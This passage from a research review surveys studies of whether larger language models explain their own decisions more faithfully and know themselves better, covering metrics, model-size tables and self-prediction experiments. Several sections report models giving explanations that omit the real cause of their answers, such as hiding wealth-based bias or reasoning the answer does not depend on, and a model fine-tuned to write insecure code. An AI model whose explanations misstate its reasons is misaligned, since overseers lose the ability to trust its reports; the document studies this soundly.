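A model may also fail because it hasn't learned to handle multiple-choice questions. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) notes that learning this format drives sudden improvements on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. This could partly explain the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, since GPT-3 did much better on the multiple-choice task after practice.

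However, fine-tuning helped much less when GPT-3 had to write the rules itself. Even after fine-tuning on correct explanations, it averaged only 6% over the ten types of rule. With five parts, this implies a p of about 0.57, close to the figure for GPT-3 without fine-tuning. Sherburn and colleagues tried between 100 and 1,000 explanations and got their best results with 500, so adding more beyond that didn't help.

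All of that success came from three types of rule. If GPT-3 had been equally likely to get each part right for every rule, its successes would have been spread much more evenly. This supports the idea that it had learned to express certain kinds of rule and little else.

Sherburn and colleagues argue that GPT-4's post-training cannot fully explain its advantage, since GPT-3 still did badly after being fine-tuned for this task. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because the fine-tuning covered only a few types of rule. General post-training covers a much wider range of instructions and might teach a model to describe patterns in a way that narrow fine-tuning does not.

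Grading errors also added some noise. GPT-4 graded the fine-tuned model's written answers, and it agreed with a human on about 95% of the 78 answers checked. Errors at that rate could raise or lower the number of correct answers slightly, but they could not account for the gap between GPT-3's success rate and GPT-4's.

### What a smoother score could settle

One way to give partial credit is to apply the rule from a model's explanation to new inputs and count how often the resulting label matches the model's own. For example, GPT-3 answered that the input contains "soft" and "oh" in alphabetical order. If the actual rule ignores order, and the two words appear in either order equally often, the stated rule will label half of the True inputs correctly. It will also label all of the False inputs correctly, because none of them contains both words. With equal numbers of True and False inputs,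 the stated rule agrees with the actual rule 75% of the time, but the same answer gets zero under strict scoring.

Giving credit for individual words would be less informative. For the rule "does not contain the word 'suffix'", GPT-3 wrote that the input contains "suffix" and a word starting with "s". This explanation includes the important word but reverses the rule, so anyone who used it to predict the model's labels would be wrong almost every time.

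Researchers could instead measure the probability that a model gives to the correct explanation. But a larger model might give more probability to a correct rule just because it is better at writing sentences that sound like rules. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows a similar effect on multiple-choice questions, where a model can become more likely during training to write both the right option and the wrong ones. The useful measure would be how much more probability the model gives to the correct rule than to a similar false one.

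If scores like these rose steadily from Ada to GPT-3, researchers could say that the ability had been growing before anyone noticed it, and they might be able to predict how the next model in the family would do. But even a smooth curve wouldn't show whether size, training data or post-training caused the improvement. It also wouldn't show whether the models were using knowledge of themselves or working out the rule from the examples in the prompt.

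The strict score would still matter even if the underlying skill had improved gradually. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that people often care about all-or-nothing results. Someone who relies on a model's explanation usually needs the whole rule, so a rise from 7% to 72% is a large change for them.

### Do other abilities appear suddenly?

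The wider debate about emergence remains open. *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists don't think the work of Schaeffer and colleagues fully dispels the idea of emergence.

Some of the best evidence for real thresholds comes from comparing models by their pretraining loss (their average error in predicting their training text) rather than their size. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text and tested them throughout training. Models with the same loss did about equally well on the tests, whatever their size. On eight of twelve tests, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and maths problems in English and Chinese, the models stayed at chance until their loss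 fell to about 2.2, then gradually improved.

For the exam questions, this pattern also appeared under smoother metrics. Du and colleagues argue that earlier work had misread the Brier score, on which lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always gives the first option 100% will average 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% will score 0.75, even though neither knows anything about the answers. Only scores below 0.75 show knowledge, and the models didn't reach them until they passed the loss threshold. Applying the same reasoning to the LaMDA results that Schaeffer and colleagues had rescored, Du and colleagues suggest that only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing, though this depends on an assumption about how the scores were calculated.

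This differs from the kind of emergence usually claimed for self-explanation, because a small model can reach a low loss if it trains on enough text. Du and colleagues mention that Meta's first 13-billion-parameter Llama model could beat GPT-3 on MMLU, which they attribute to more training text and better filtering. These may also help models state rules, which could help explain why Llama 3.3 70B did well on a similar task despite being smaller than GPT-3. However, the threshold of 2.2 applies only to the text that Du and colleagues trained their models on, so we can't use it to determine whether GPT-3 was above or below a threshold for self-explanation.

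Fine-tuning can also move a threshold. Snell and colleagues tested versions of OpenLLaMA with 3 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, saved at different points in training. On tasks such as MMLU and maths word problems, the weaker versions performed at chance when given only a few examples in the prompt. With fine-tuning on the task, models began to beat chance earlier in pretraining, and more fine-tuning data moved this point earlier still.

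The shift was regular enough that Snell and colleagues could use the 3-billion-parameter models alone to estimate when larger models would start to succeed without fine-tuning. For MMLU and the maths problems, they could make this estimate from models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed for success. For two other tasks, they needed models trained with about half. They also found that the jump on MMLU and a test of common sense remained when they measured the probability of the correct answer.

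Sherburn and colleagues' work on GPT-3 resembles part of this experiment. If GPT-3 had been just short of being able to state rules, one might expect fine-tuning on explanations to push it over the threshold, but for most types of rule it didn't. They fine-tuned only one size of model, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning moved the threshold. Fine-tuning several sizes on different amounts of data would be more informative, but the reason for any shift would still be unclear. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up the learning of a new one.

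Chance may also play a part. Training runs with the same data and model size can differ in their random starting values and the order of the data. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on addition from 200 different random starts at each size, using numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well and one that did badly. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump if one model happened to fail and the next larger one happened to succeed.

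The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so strict scoring did not cause the split. They saw a similar split in Qwen2.5 language models after randomly resetting part of the final layers and training the models further on a mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some of the 80 models with 0.5 billion parameters learned to answer in the right format, and others scored near zero. All of the 1.5-billion-parameter models performed at about chance or better.

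The addition task also had a real minimum model size. Models with only one layer never learned to handle the longer numbers, however wide they were. But the first successes came at sizes where most models still failed, so testing one model per size could make the minimum look larger than it was. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each come from a single pretraining run. If learning to state rules depends on luck in the same way, another model of GPT-3's size, trained on the same text, might have done considerably better or worse.

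## Do explanations of single decisions become more faithful as models grow?

Sherburn and colleagues compared how well five models, one of unknown size, could state rules. Researchers who study explanations of single decisions have tested many more models, often several sizes from the same family. Most of these studies use counterfactuals. The researchers alter a question slightly, see whether the model's answer changes, and check whether its explanation accounts for the result.

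In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) inserted single words into questions. In one question, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B read that a teacher was warning her students about their behaviour in a museum. It had to decide whether this text implied, contradicted or left open the statement that a teacher was trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. The model was almost certain that the text left it open. When the researchers changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", the model gave "contradiction" a probability of 97%. It explained that telling students to be quiet contradicts the idea of them exultantly enjoying the trip. This explanation counts as faithful because it mentions the word that changed the answer.

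In another question, an older man was sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and the model had to decide whether the man was outdoors. At first it gave a 99.8% probability that the text left this open. When "building" was changed to "greyish building", it gave a 94% probability that the man was outdoors. Its explanation was that he was sweeping the ground, which had also been true before the change, and it didn't mention the word "greyish". Siegel and colleagues count this explanation as unfaithful. A reader would have had no reason to suspect it, since few people would expect the colour of a building to matter.

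### Why a model can win by repeating the question

After many such insertions, every case falls into one of four groups:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits the word |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | a | b |
| Answer stays the same | c | d |

An older test, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses only the top row. Its score is a/(a + b), the share of influential words that the explanations mention. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation, which mentions every inserted word but doesn't show which ones mattered.

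Siegel and colleagues therefore use a score that also counts the bottom row. They call it the phi-CCT, short for phi-Correlational Counterfactual Test:

phi-CCT = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

This is the correlation between a word changing the answer and the explanation mentioning it. A score of 1 means that the explanations mention all the influential words and no others. A model that mentions words at random scores about 0. For a model that always repeats the question, b and d are both zero, so the top of the fraction is zero too. (Strictly, the score is then undefined, because the bottom is also zero.)

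An earlier version of the test, the CCT, measured how much the model's probabilities shifted rather than just whether its answer changed. Developers of proprietary models don't always reveal these probabilities. The simpler phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT scores, compared with 9% for the 2023 test.

The phi-CCT has its own weakness, as it can favour short explanations when few of the inserted words change a model's answer. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 inserted words do. A terse model mentions 5 of those 10 words (50%) and 99 of the other 990 (10%). A wordy model mentions 9 of the 10 (90%) and 495 of the 990 (50%). Both mention influential words 40 percentage points more often than the rest, but the terse model scores 0.13 and the wordy one 0.08. If half of the inserted words had changed the answer and these percentages had stayed the same, both models would have scored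 0.44. Influential words were about this rare on one of the three tasks that Siegel and colleagues used, where only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B.

Their second score, F-AUROC, doesn't depend on how rare influential words are. The researchers ask each model for explanations of five different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", with one setting that gives no instruction about length. For each length they calculate a hit rate, h = a/(a + b), and a false-alarm rate, f = c/(c + d). They plot these as points on a graph, add the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), and measure the area under the outermost line joining the points:

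F-AUROC = Σ ½(hᵢ + hᵢ₊₁)(fᵢ₊₁ − fᵢ)

Here i numbers the corners of that line from left to right. The terse habit gives the point f = 0.1, h = 0.5, and the wordy habit gives f = 0.5, h = 0.9. Either habit alone gives an area of 0.70, and a model that could do both on request would have an area of 0.78. A model that only repeats the question has an area of 0.5, the lowest possible value.

### Seventy-five models

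Siegel and colleagues applied these tests to 34 base models and 41 post-trained models from 13 families, some with as few as 500 million parameters. The questions covered how two sentences relate, everyday knowledge, and which of two sentences violates common sense. For each task, the researchers tested 20,000 insertions, keeping only the most natural-sounding 5% of the altered sentences they had generated.

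Within each model family, larger models gave more faithful explanations. Faithfulness also rose with task accuracy on every faithfulness score the researchers used, and F-AUROC followed accuracy most closely. Because F-AUROC adjusts for differences in explanation length, wordiness probably does not account for the trend.

In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models mentioned more of the influential words without mentioning more of the others. Post-training a model of a given size, by contrast, often just made it mention more of both or fewer of both. The effect of post-training on the phi-CCT varied by task. Base models, which had human-written explanations in their prompts, scored highest on the sentence-pair task, while post-trained models scored highest on everyday knowledge. Much of this difference may be due to the length of the explanations, since the base models copied the length of the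 human examples.

Output format is a more serious problem for the smallest models. Some of them could not give their answers in the requested form, and the researchers marked those answers as wrong. These models therefore scored worse than guessing, and in some settings they left few usable answers for estimating faithfulness.

The scoring is also crude, because it only checks whether the explanation contains the inserted word. An explanation that calls the word irrelevant still counts as mentioning it, but one that uses a synonym does not. A word that adds a second good reason for the same answer counts as having no influence, even if the model relied on it.

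A deeper problem is that larger models may just be easier to explain. When a word like "exultantly" changes the answer, almost any sensible explanation will mention it, but almost none will mention a word like "greyish" when it has the same effect. If small models react to words like "greyish" more often than large ones do, they would get lower scores even if they wrote their explanations in exactly the same way.

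Siegel and colleagues share the concern mentioned earlier that where a problem has one natural solution, a model can be faithful just by giving the reason most people would. In support, they note that base models imitating human explanations were about as faithful as post-trained models explaining themselves. They suggest using problems with several routes to the answer, and inserting words that affect only some of the routes. A model that accurately reported its route could then be more faithful than one that gave the most natural reason.

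### Models that edit their own inputs

Kalyvas and colleagues found an even stronger effect of size in the test described earlier, in which a model edits a text to flip its own label. Their ten models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and the prompts asked for as few changes as possible. One task was to say whether a film review was positive or negative, and the other was to say whether one sentence followed from another. With the simplest of three prompts, the edits flipped the label this often:

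| Model | Film reviews (%) | Sentence pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3B | 43.7 | 20.7 |
| Llama 8B | 79.9 | 64.8 |
| Llama 70B | 82.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen 3B | 21.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 80.9 | 84.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 92.0 | 94.7 |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0 | 93.7 |

Across both tasks and all three prompts, Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that each doubling in size adds an average of about 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 to 15. The rise is steep among smaller models and then levels off. At the average rate, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters, slightly more than three doublings, would add about 37 points, but Llama gained only 2.5 on film reviews. When the original labelling was still visible in the conversation, the 8-billion-parameter model flipped its label 96.5% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter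 model 96.0%.

These flips probably don't require self-knowledge. The prompt told the model which label to aim for, and someone who had never used the model could change "dull" to "engaging" throughout a review and expect any competent classifier to call the result positive. To succeed, a model must rewrite text on request and label texts sensibly. A model that called every review negative would score zero no matter how well it edited. The smallest Llama model's 3% could come from a failure of this kind, which would make it weak evidence about whether the model can explain itself.

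The 12-point estimate controls for the task, the model family and the prompt, but not for how accurately each model labels texts. The researchers also did not test the models on each other's edits. If another model's edits flipped a model's label as often as its own edits did, the skill would not involve self-knowledge.

Larger models' edits also matched human judgments of evidence more closely. On film reviews, the share of Qwen's edits that fell within passages human annotators had marked as evidence rose from 30% in the smallest model to 58% in the largest, averaged over the prompts. Kalyvas and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions, but the same pattern would appear if larger models were only better at guessing what people consider important.

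### Finding the smallest change

General skill is less likely to be enough when a model has to find the smallest edit that would flip its answer. That edit depends on the model's own decision boundary, the line between inputs that get one answer and inputs that get the other. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on this, using questions simple enough that they could map the whole boundary. In one task, the model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000, and the researchers asked each model about all 1,920 possible combinations.

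They could then measure how far each edit overshot:

excess distance = d(original, model's edit) − d(original, nearest input with the other answer)

The distance d runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the dataset.

When asked only for an edit that would flip the answer, models nearly always provided one. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but its edits overshot by an average of 16% of the full range on the income task, 42% on a house-price task and 50% on a heart-disease task. Asked how a house would have to differ for the model to value it at over $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The model would indeed value that house at over $1.5 million, but the user learns almost nothing about which smaller changes would also be enough.

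When asked for the smallest possible change, the models made the opposite error and often changed too little. On the income task, the share of edits that flipped the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Averaged over models and tasks, only 15% of edits were the smallest that would flip the answer, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

More capable models had no clear advantage. On the income task, Gemma 2 27B found the smallest change 31.5% of the time, compared with 26.2% for o3 and 8.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. On house prices, o3 did best, at 23.9%. All the open models had at least 27 billion parameters, so we can't tell from this study whether very small models would have done worse. The results do suggest that a model can have a high flip rate, like those in the table above, and still be poor at locating its own decision boundary. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text each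 edit preserved but could not check whether a smaller edit would have worked, because there are too many possible texts to search.

The failures don't seem to come from unstable answers. When the income question was reworded in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its unsuccessful edits failed under every wording. Trouble measuring distance doesn't fully explain the failures either, because the three reasoning models (models trained to reason at length before answering) picked the closest of four candidates at least 98% of the time.

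Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found a likelier cause in 30 samples of written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 70B, a reasoning model built on Llama. The model compared possible edits carefully but never tried to predict how it would answer the edited question. It often wrote as if the decision belonged to another model that it couldn't consult. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. The researchers point out that ordinary training rarely rewards a model for predicting what it would say in a separate conversation. If that is the reason, scaling up the same training is unlikely to fix the problem.

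### Explanations that help someone else predict the model

Mayne and colleagues (2026), whose driving dilemma appears above, judged explanations by how much they help an observer predict the model's answers. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient with heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, receives this diagnosis and predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

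The researchers score the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible, and call this normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen 3 0.6B, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 65.7% to 69.5%, closing 11% of the gap to perfect accuracy. For Qwen 3 32B, they raised it from 71.2% to 81.4%, closing 36% of the gap.

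The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Except in the moral dilemmas, the two questions in a pair differed in at most two details. Five predictors made the guesses, and the table shows their average results. It lists the models in each family from smallest to largest, or from the cheaper to the more capable where the developer doesn't reveal the size.

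| Family | Normalized simulatability gain (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B: 11.0; 1.7B: 15.8; 4B: 24.2; 8B: 29.2; 14B: 33.9; 32B: 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 17.5; 4B: 36.5; 12B: 33.7; 27B: 34.9 |
| GPT-5 | nano: 32.8; mini: 34.3; GPT-5.2: 34.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku: 26.8; Sonnet: 33.8; Opus: 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 | Flash: 30.8; Pro: 28.4 |

Qwen 3 improved with each step up in size, while the proprietary models showed no clear trend. Gemma 3 peaked at 4 billion parameters, and that model had the highest score of all 18. Mayne and colleagues suggest that faithfulness depends on size only up to a modest level of capability.

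Seriously misleading explanations, those after which all five predictors guessed wrong, followed a similar pattern. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B and 12.9% for Gemma 3 1B, but between 5.8% and 8.8% for the eight larger models with published figures. Gemini 3 Pro, at 7.8%, did no better than Qwen 3 32B, at 7.4%.

The larger models' scores level off below their estimated maximum. That maximum is less than 100% because some of the models' answers vary from one attempt to the next, so no explanation could make them perfectly predictable. Mayne and colleagues estimate it at 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B.

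The steady rise in Qwen 3 depends partly on the comparison. A further experiment measured the predictors' starting accuracy without showing them the original question and answer or the explanation. The smallest Qwen model then had the largest gain instead of the smallest. It gave the same answer to almost every question in a dataset, and predictors could learn this from a single example, so the explanation added little once they had seen one answer. A faithful explanation from such a model might have been "I nearly always say yes", whatever the patient's blood pressure. A model that gives medical reasons instead will seem unfaithful, but the underlying problem may be that it can't do the task.

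Averages also hide failures on particular subjects. Gains were highest on the diabetes questions, at 43%, and lowest on the moral dilemmas, at 6%. All four Gemma 3 models had negative scores on the dilemmas (−30% for Gemma 3 12B), meaning their explanations made predictions worse.

### How much does it help that the model is explaining itself?

An explanation might help a predictor simply because it contains sensible remarks about the question. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They compared both Gemini models and the top three models from each other family.

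In all five families, a model's own explanations helped predictors anticipate its answers more than another model's explanations did. The advantage ranged from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave their job. GPT-5.2 put most weight on the employee's short time at the company, and Claude on a mixture of low pay, junior position, age and education. When the employee was given more education and a longer time at the company, the two models disagreed. All five predictors got the answer right after reading the model's own explanation and wrong after reading the other model's.

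This is some of the better evidence that explanations of single decisions contain information about the model itself. Some of the advantage could come from reasoning that the model wrote before its answer and the outside model never saw, but Gemma 3 models, which don't write such reasoning, had an advantage too.

However, the advantage is small compared with the total benefit. In the GPT-5 family, which had the largest gap, the models' own explanations produced a gain of 35.9%, and outside explanations produced 31.7%. A model with no inside knowledge could therefore provide nearly nine-tenths of the benefit, so an increase in the total score with size could come entirely from better general explanations.

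It is unclear whether the advantage grows with model size. When Mayne and colleagues included the smaller models, the advantage rose to 4.0 points for Qwen 3 and fell to 0.8 for Gemma 3, but this also added weaker outside explainers. Models whose explanations were more useful overall tended to have a larger advantage. More reasoning before the answer made little difference to faithfulness. Early results from successive versions of the OLMo 3 model suggest that faithfulness may increase during post-training.

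### When newer models score lower

Not every study finds even a modest benefit from size. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), by Parcalabescu and Frank, had mixed results, according to Mayne and colleagues. It compares the parts of the input that influenced a model's answer with those that influenced its explanation, assuming the two should match. This differs from checking what the explanation says, because the words that influenced the answer can also influence the explanation without being named in it as reasons.

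Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, found that an older model did better than two newer ones. They had GPT-4o identify the separate pieces of information in a question, such as a person's age or gender, and then remove or change one at a time. For each piece, they measured its effect on the model's answers and how often the explanations presented it as a reason. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between the two:

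F(x) = corr(effect on answers, rate of mention in explanations)

On questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5's explanations scored 0.75 for faithfulness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.62 and GPT-4o's 0.56. On medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The estimates are very uncertain because each task had only 30 questions. On the bias questions, the 90% interval was 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. The developers don't disclose the sizes of these models, so the comparison is better evidence about newer models than about larger ones.

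A model can score lower without explaining itself any differently, as one of the bias questions shows. A rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question is who is generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that this was undetermined. Without the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently made them more cautious, but their explanations cited only the ambiguity of the question.

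Both GPT models always mentioned what the two men were doing and almost never mentioned wealth, but GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question and GPT-4o scored −0.34. The men's actions considerably affected GPT-3.5's answers but hardly affected GPT-4o's, which depended mostly on wealth. Matton and colleagues attribute this kind of caution to safety training, and found that it distorted GPT-4o's explanations more than GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5's explanations more often masked actual social bias, which they note may be more harmful.

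These results are compatible with the rising trend that Siegel and colleagues found. A model had no obvious reason to leave anything out when explaining its answers to their everyday questions, but a full account of its reasons conflicts with its training when a question involves wealth, race or gender. If developers apply more safety training to their newer and larger models, faithfulness could rise with size on everyday questions and fall on these sensitive ones.

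Mixing model families can also hide an effect of size. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the faithfulness of 12 reasoning models' written reasoning, as judged by Claude Sonnet. The number of active parameters (those a model uses for each word) accounted for only 7% of the variation. QwQ and OLMo 3.1 Think, which both have 32 billion parameters, scored 56% and 81%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 85%, though it uses only 5.1 billion parameters per word. Differences in training evidently matter a lot, and they could mask an effect of size within each family.

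### Reasoning that the model doesn't need

The best-known evidence against the idea that larger models are more faithful concerns a different kind of faithfulness, that of the reasoning that models write before they answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Brauner and colleagues, 2023) concluded that more capable models often produce less faithful reasoning, and that smaller models might be the better choice where faithfulness matters.

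Their tests, as summarised in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), remove the model's reasoning, add mistakes to it, reword it or replace it with meaningless filler. If the model gives the same answer without its reasoning, the answer probably didn't depend on it. The comparison of sizes used models from one proprietary family, with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters. As size increased, faithfulness rose and then fell.

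Siegel and colleagues call this causal faithfulness, meaning that the answer depends on the written reasoning. They study what they call explanatory faithfulness, meaning that the explanation correctly describes how the model decides. An explanation written after the answer can't be causally faithful, but it can still describe the decision correctly.

As models grow, their answers can depend less on the steps they write out, even as those steps describe their calculations more accurately. Suppose a small model needs to write out the steps of a sum, while a large one can do the sum without them. If researchers delete the steps, only the small model's answer changes. The large model then counts as less faithful on this test, even if the steps it wrote correctly describe how it calculates. On a harder sum, the large model might need the steps too. Lanham and colleagues related the pattern to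 how well the models could do each task.

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) repeated the measurements on three families of open models, including Llama 2. The paper raises the possibility that such a score partly reflects how good a model is at the task.

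## Do larger models know themselves better, or do they only guess better?

A larger model can describe itself more accurately without knowing itself any better. Larger models are usually better at predicting text of all kinds, including what other models will write. Their own answers may also be easier to predict, because larger models more often give the sensible answer. Either difference would raise a model's score on a test of self-description.

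To separate self-knowledge from good guessing, researchers bring in an outsider. They give a second model, B, the same information about model A's behaviour that A receives, then ask both to predict what A will do:

advantage = accuracy of A predicting A − accuracy of B predicting A

Suppose a small model correctly predicts 55 of its own answers to 100 new questions, and an outsider correctly predicts 45 of the same 100 answers. A larger model predicts 75 of its own answers, and an outsider predicts 74. The larger model predicts its own answers much more accurately, but it beats the outsider by only one answer, while the small model beat its outsider by ten. A researcher who saw only the rise from 55 to 75 might wrongly conclude that self-knowledge had grown.

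Model A could predict its own behavior better than model B does just because A is the stronger predictor, so researchers also test both models on B's behavior. If each model predicts itself better than the other does, a difference in general ability can't explain both results. Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison by replacing models' explanations of their own individual decisions with explanations from outsiders.

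### Judging one's own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had each model answer questions, then asked it whether each answer was true. On almost all tasks, from trivia to programming, larger models were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Wei and colleagues included this self-check in their list of emergent abilities.

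However, the check mainly tests a model's knowledge of the world rather than of itself. A model that knows who the third US president was can reject "James Monroe" no matter where the answer came from. Models of every size found it easier to judge answers written by smaller models.

A second task came closer to self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues had the models answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained them to predict from the question alone how often they would be right. The models produced this prediction through an extra numerical output, not in words. After training on trivia, larger models made better predictions on arithmetic, code and story completion than smaller ones did. The predictions also changed with the information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, the largest model put its chance of knowing at 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article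 about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised that to 78%.

A model could often predict whether it can answer a question by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different pretraining text. On questions that only model A could answer, A's average predicted chance of answering correctly was 46% and B's was 41%. On questions that only B could answer, B's average was 48% and A's was 41%.

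They also trained each model on the other's record of right and wrong answers. They scored the predictions by how often a question the target model could answer ranked above one it couldn't. B was slightly better than A at predicting which questions B could answer (0.872 against 0.846), but the two were equally good at predicting which ones A could answer (0.863 each). The researchers ran this comparison at only one size, so it can't show whether the improvement with size came from self-knowledge.

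In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about activations. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model that had read the same question. Across all questions, the other model's activations usually worked about as well. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, which could have hidden an advantage of using a model's own activations.

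On the questions where only one of the two models was right, a model's own activations worked slightly better than the other model's for facts, but not for maths. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that recalling a fact depends on the model's own memory, whereas the difficulty of a maths problem depends on the problem. Most of their models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Qwen 3 32B had an advantage on two of the three factual datasets, but it was no larger than the smaller models' advantages. These results come from probes, not from the models' own reports.

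### Predicting one's own behaviour

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward*, in which Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts. In one example, the model had to name the second character of its reply if asked to complete a sentence beginning "Early in 1931, the". The reply would have been "Kingdom of Nejd", so the right answer was "i". Models also had to predict whether they would give an even number or choose the more wealth-seeking option. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

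At first the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Binder and colleagues then trained other models on the same kind of examples to act as outsiders.

Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, correctly predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. More training data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

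A further experiment tested whether a model's predictions would change when its behaviour did. The researchers took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed its answers to other prompts. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although it had not been trained to predict the new behaviour.

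Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To name the second character of its reply to "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally produce "Fuji" and then report the "u". This would explain why the models failed when the reply was long. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response.

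The advantage also disappeared when the task was to predict whether the model would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", which matters more to overseers. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. The training did not consistently improve performance on broader tests of self-knowledge either.

There is little evidence about the effect of size. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points, and Binder and colleagues attribute this small advantage to its weaker general abilities. But OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either of its models in the study, and the study included no small open model, so the difference could also come from training.

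### Describing a habit learned in fine-tuning

Betley and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned a habit without ever seeing a description of it. The models could describe the habit when asked, according to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). For example, a model that had learned to write insecure code could state that its code was insecure.

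Bozoukov and colleagues used three of the earlier tasks to look for the smallest change that would produce this effect. The first taught a model to prefer gambles to safe rewards, the second taught a model to write insecure code, and the third was a game in which the model had to get someone to say a particular word, such as "ring", without using the word itself.

They fine-tuned the models with low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights alone and add a small correction to them:

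h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

Here x is the input to a layer, h is its output, W holds the original weights and α sets the strength of the correction. Training changes only the matrices B and A, and their rank, r, limits how complex the correction can be. When r is 1, B is a single column, so the correction always pushes the output along the same line, and only the amount and sign depend on the input. The researchers also tried adding one fixed vector to the activations without changing the weights.

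The table shows the percentage of answers that correctly described the habit:

| Change to the model | Risky choices, Gemma 2 9B | Insecure code, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | "Ring", Gemma 2 27B | "Spring", Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 32, all layers | 100 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| Rank 1, one layer | 100 | 85 | 66 | 56 |
| One fixed vector | 100 | 87 | 66 | 61 |

A 9-billion-parameter model can therefore describe at least one learned habit after a very simple change. The table doesn't show that smaller models are better at this, because each model had a different task. "Do you prefer risk or safety?" is also easier to answer than a question about which word the model has learned to get somebody to say.

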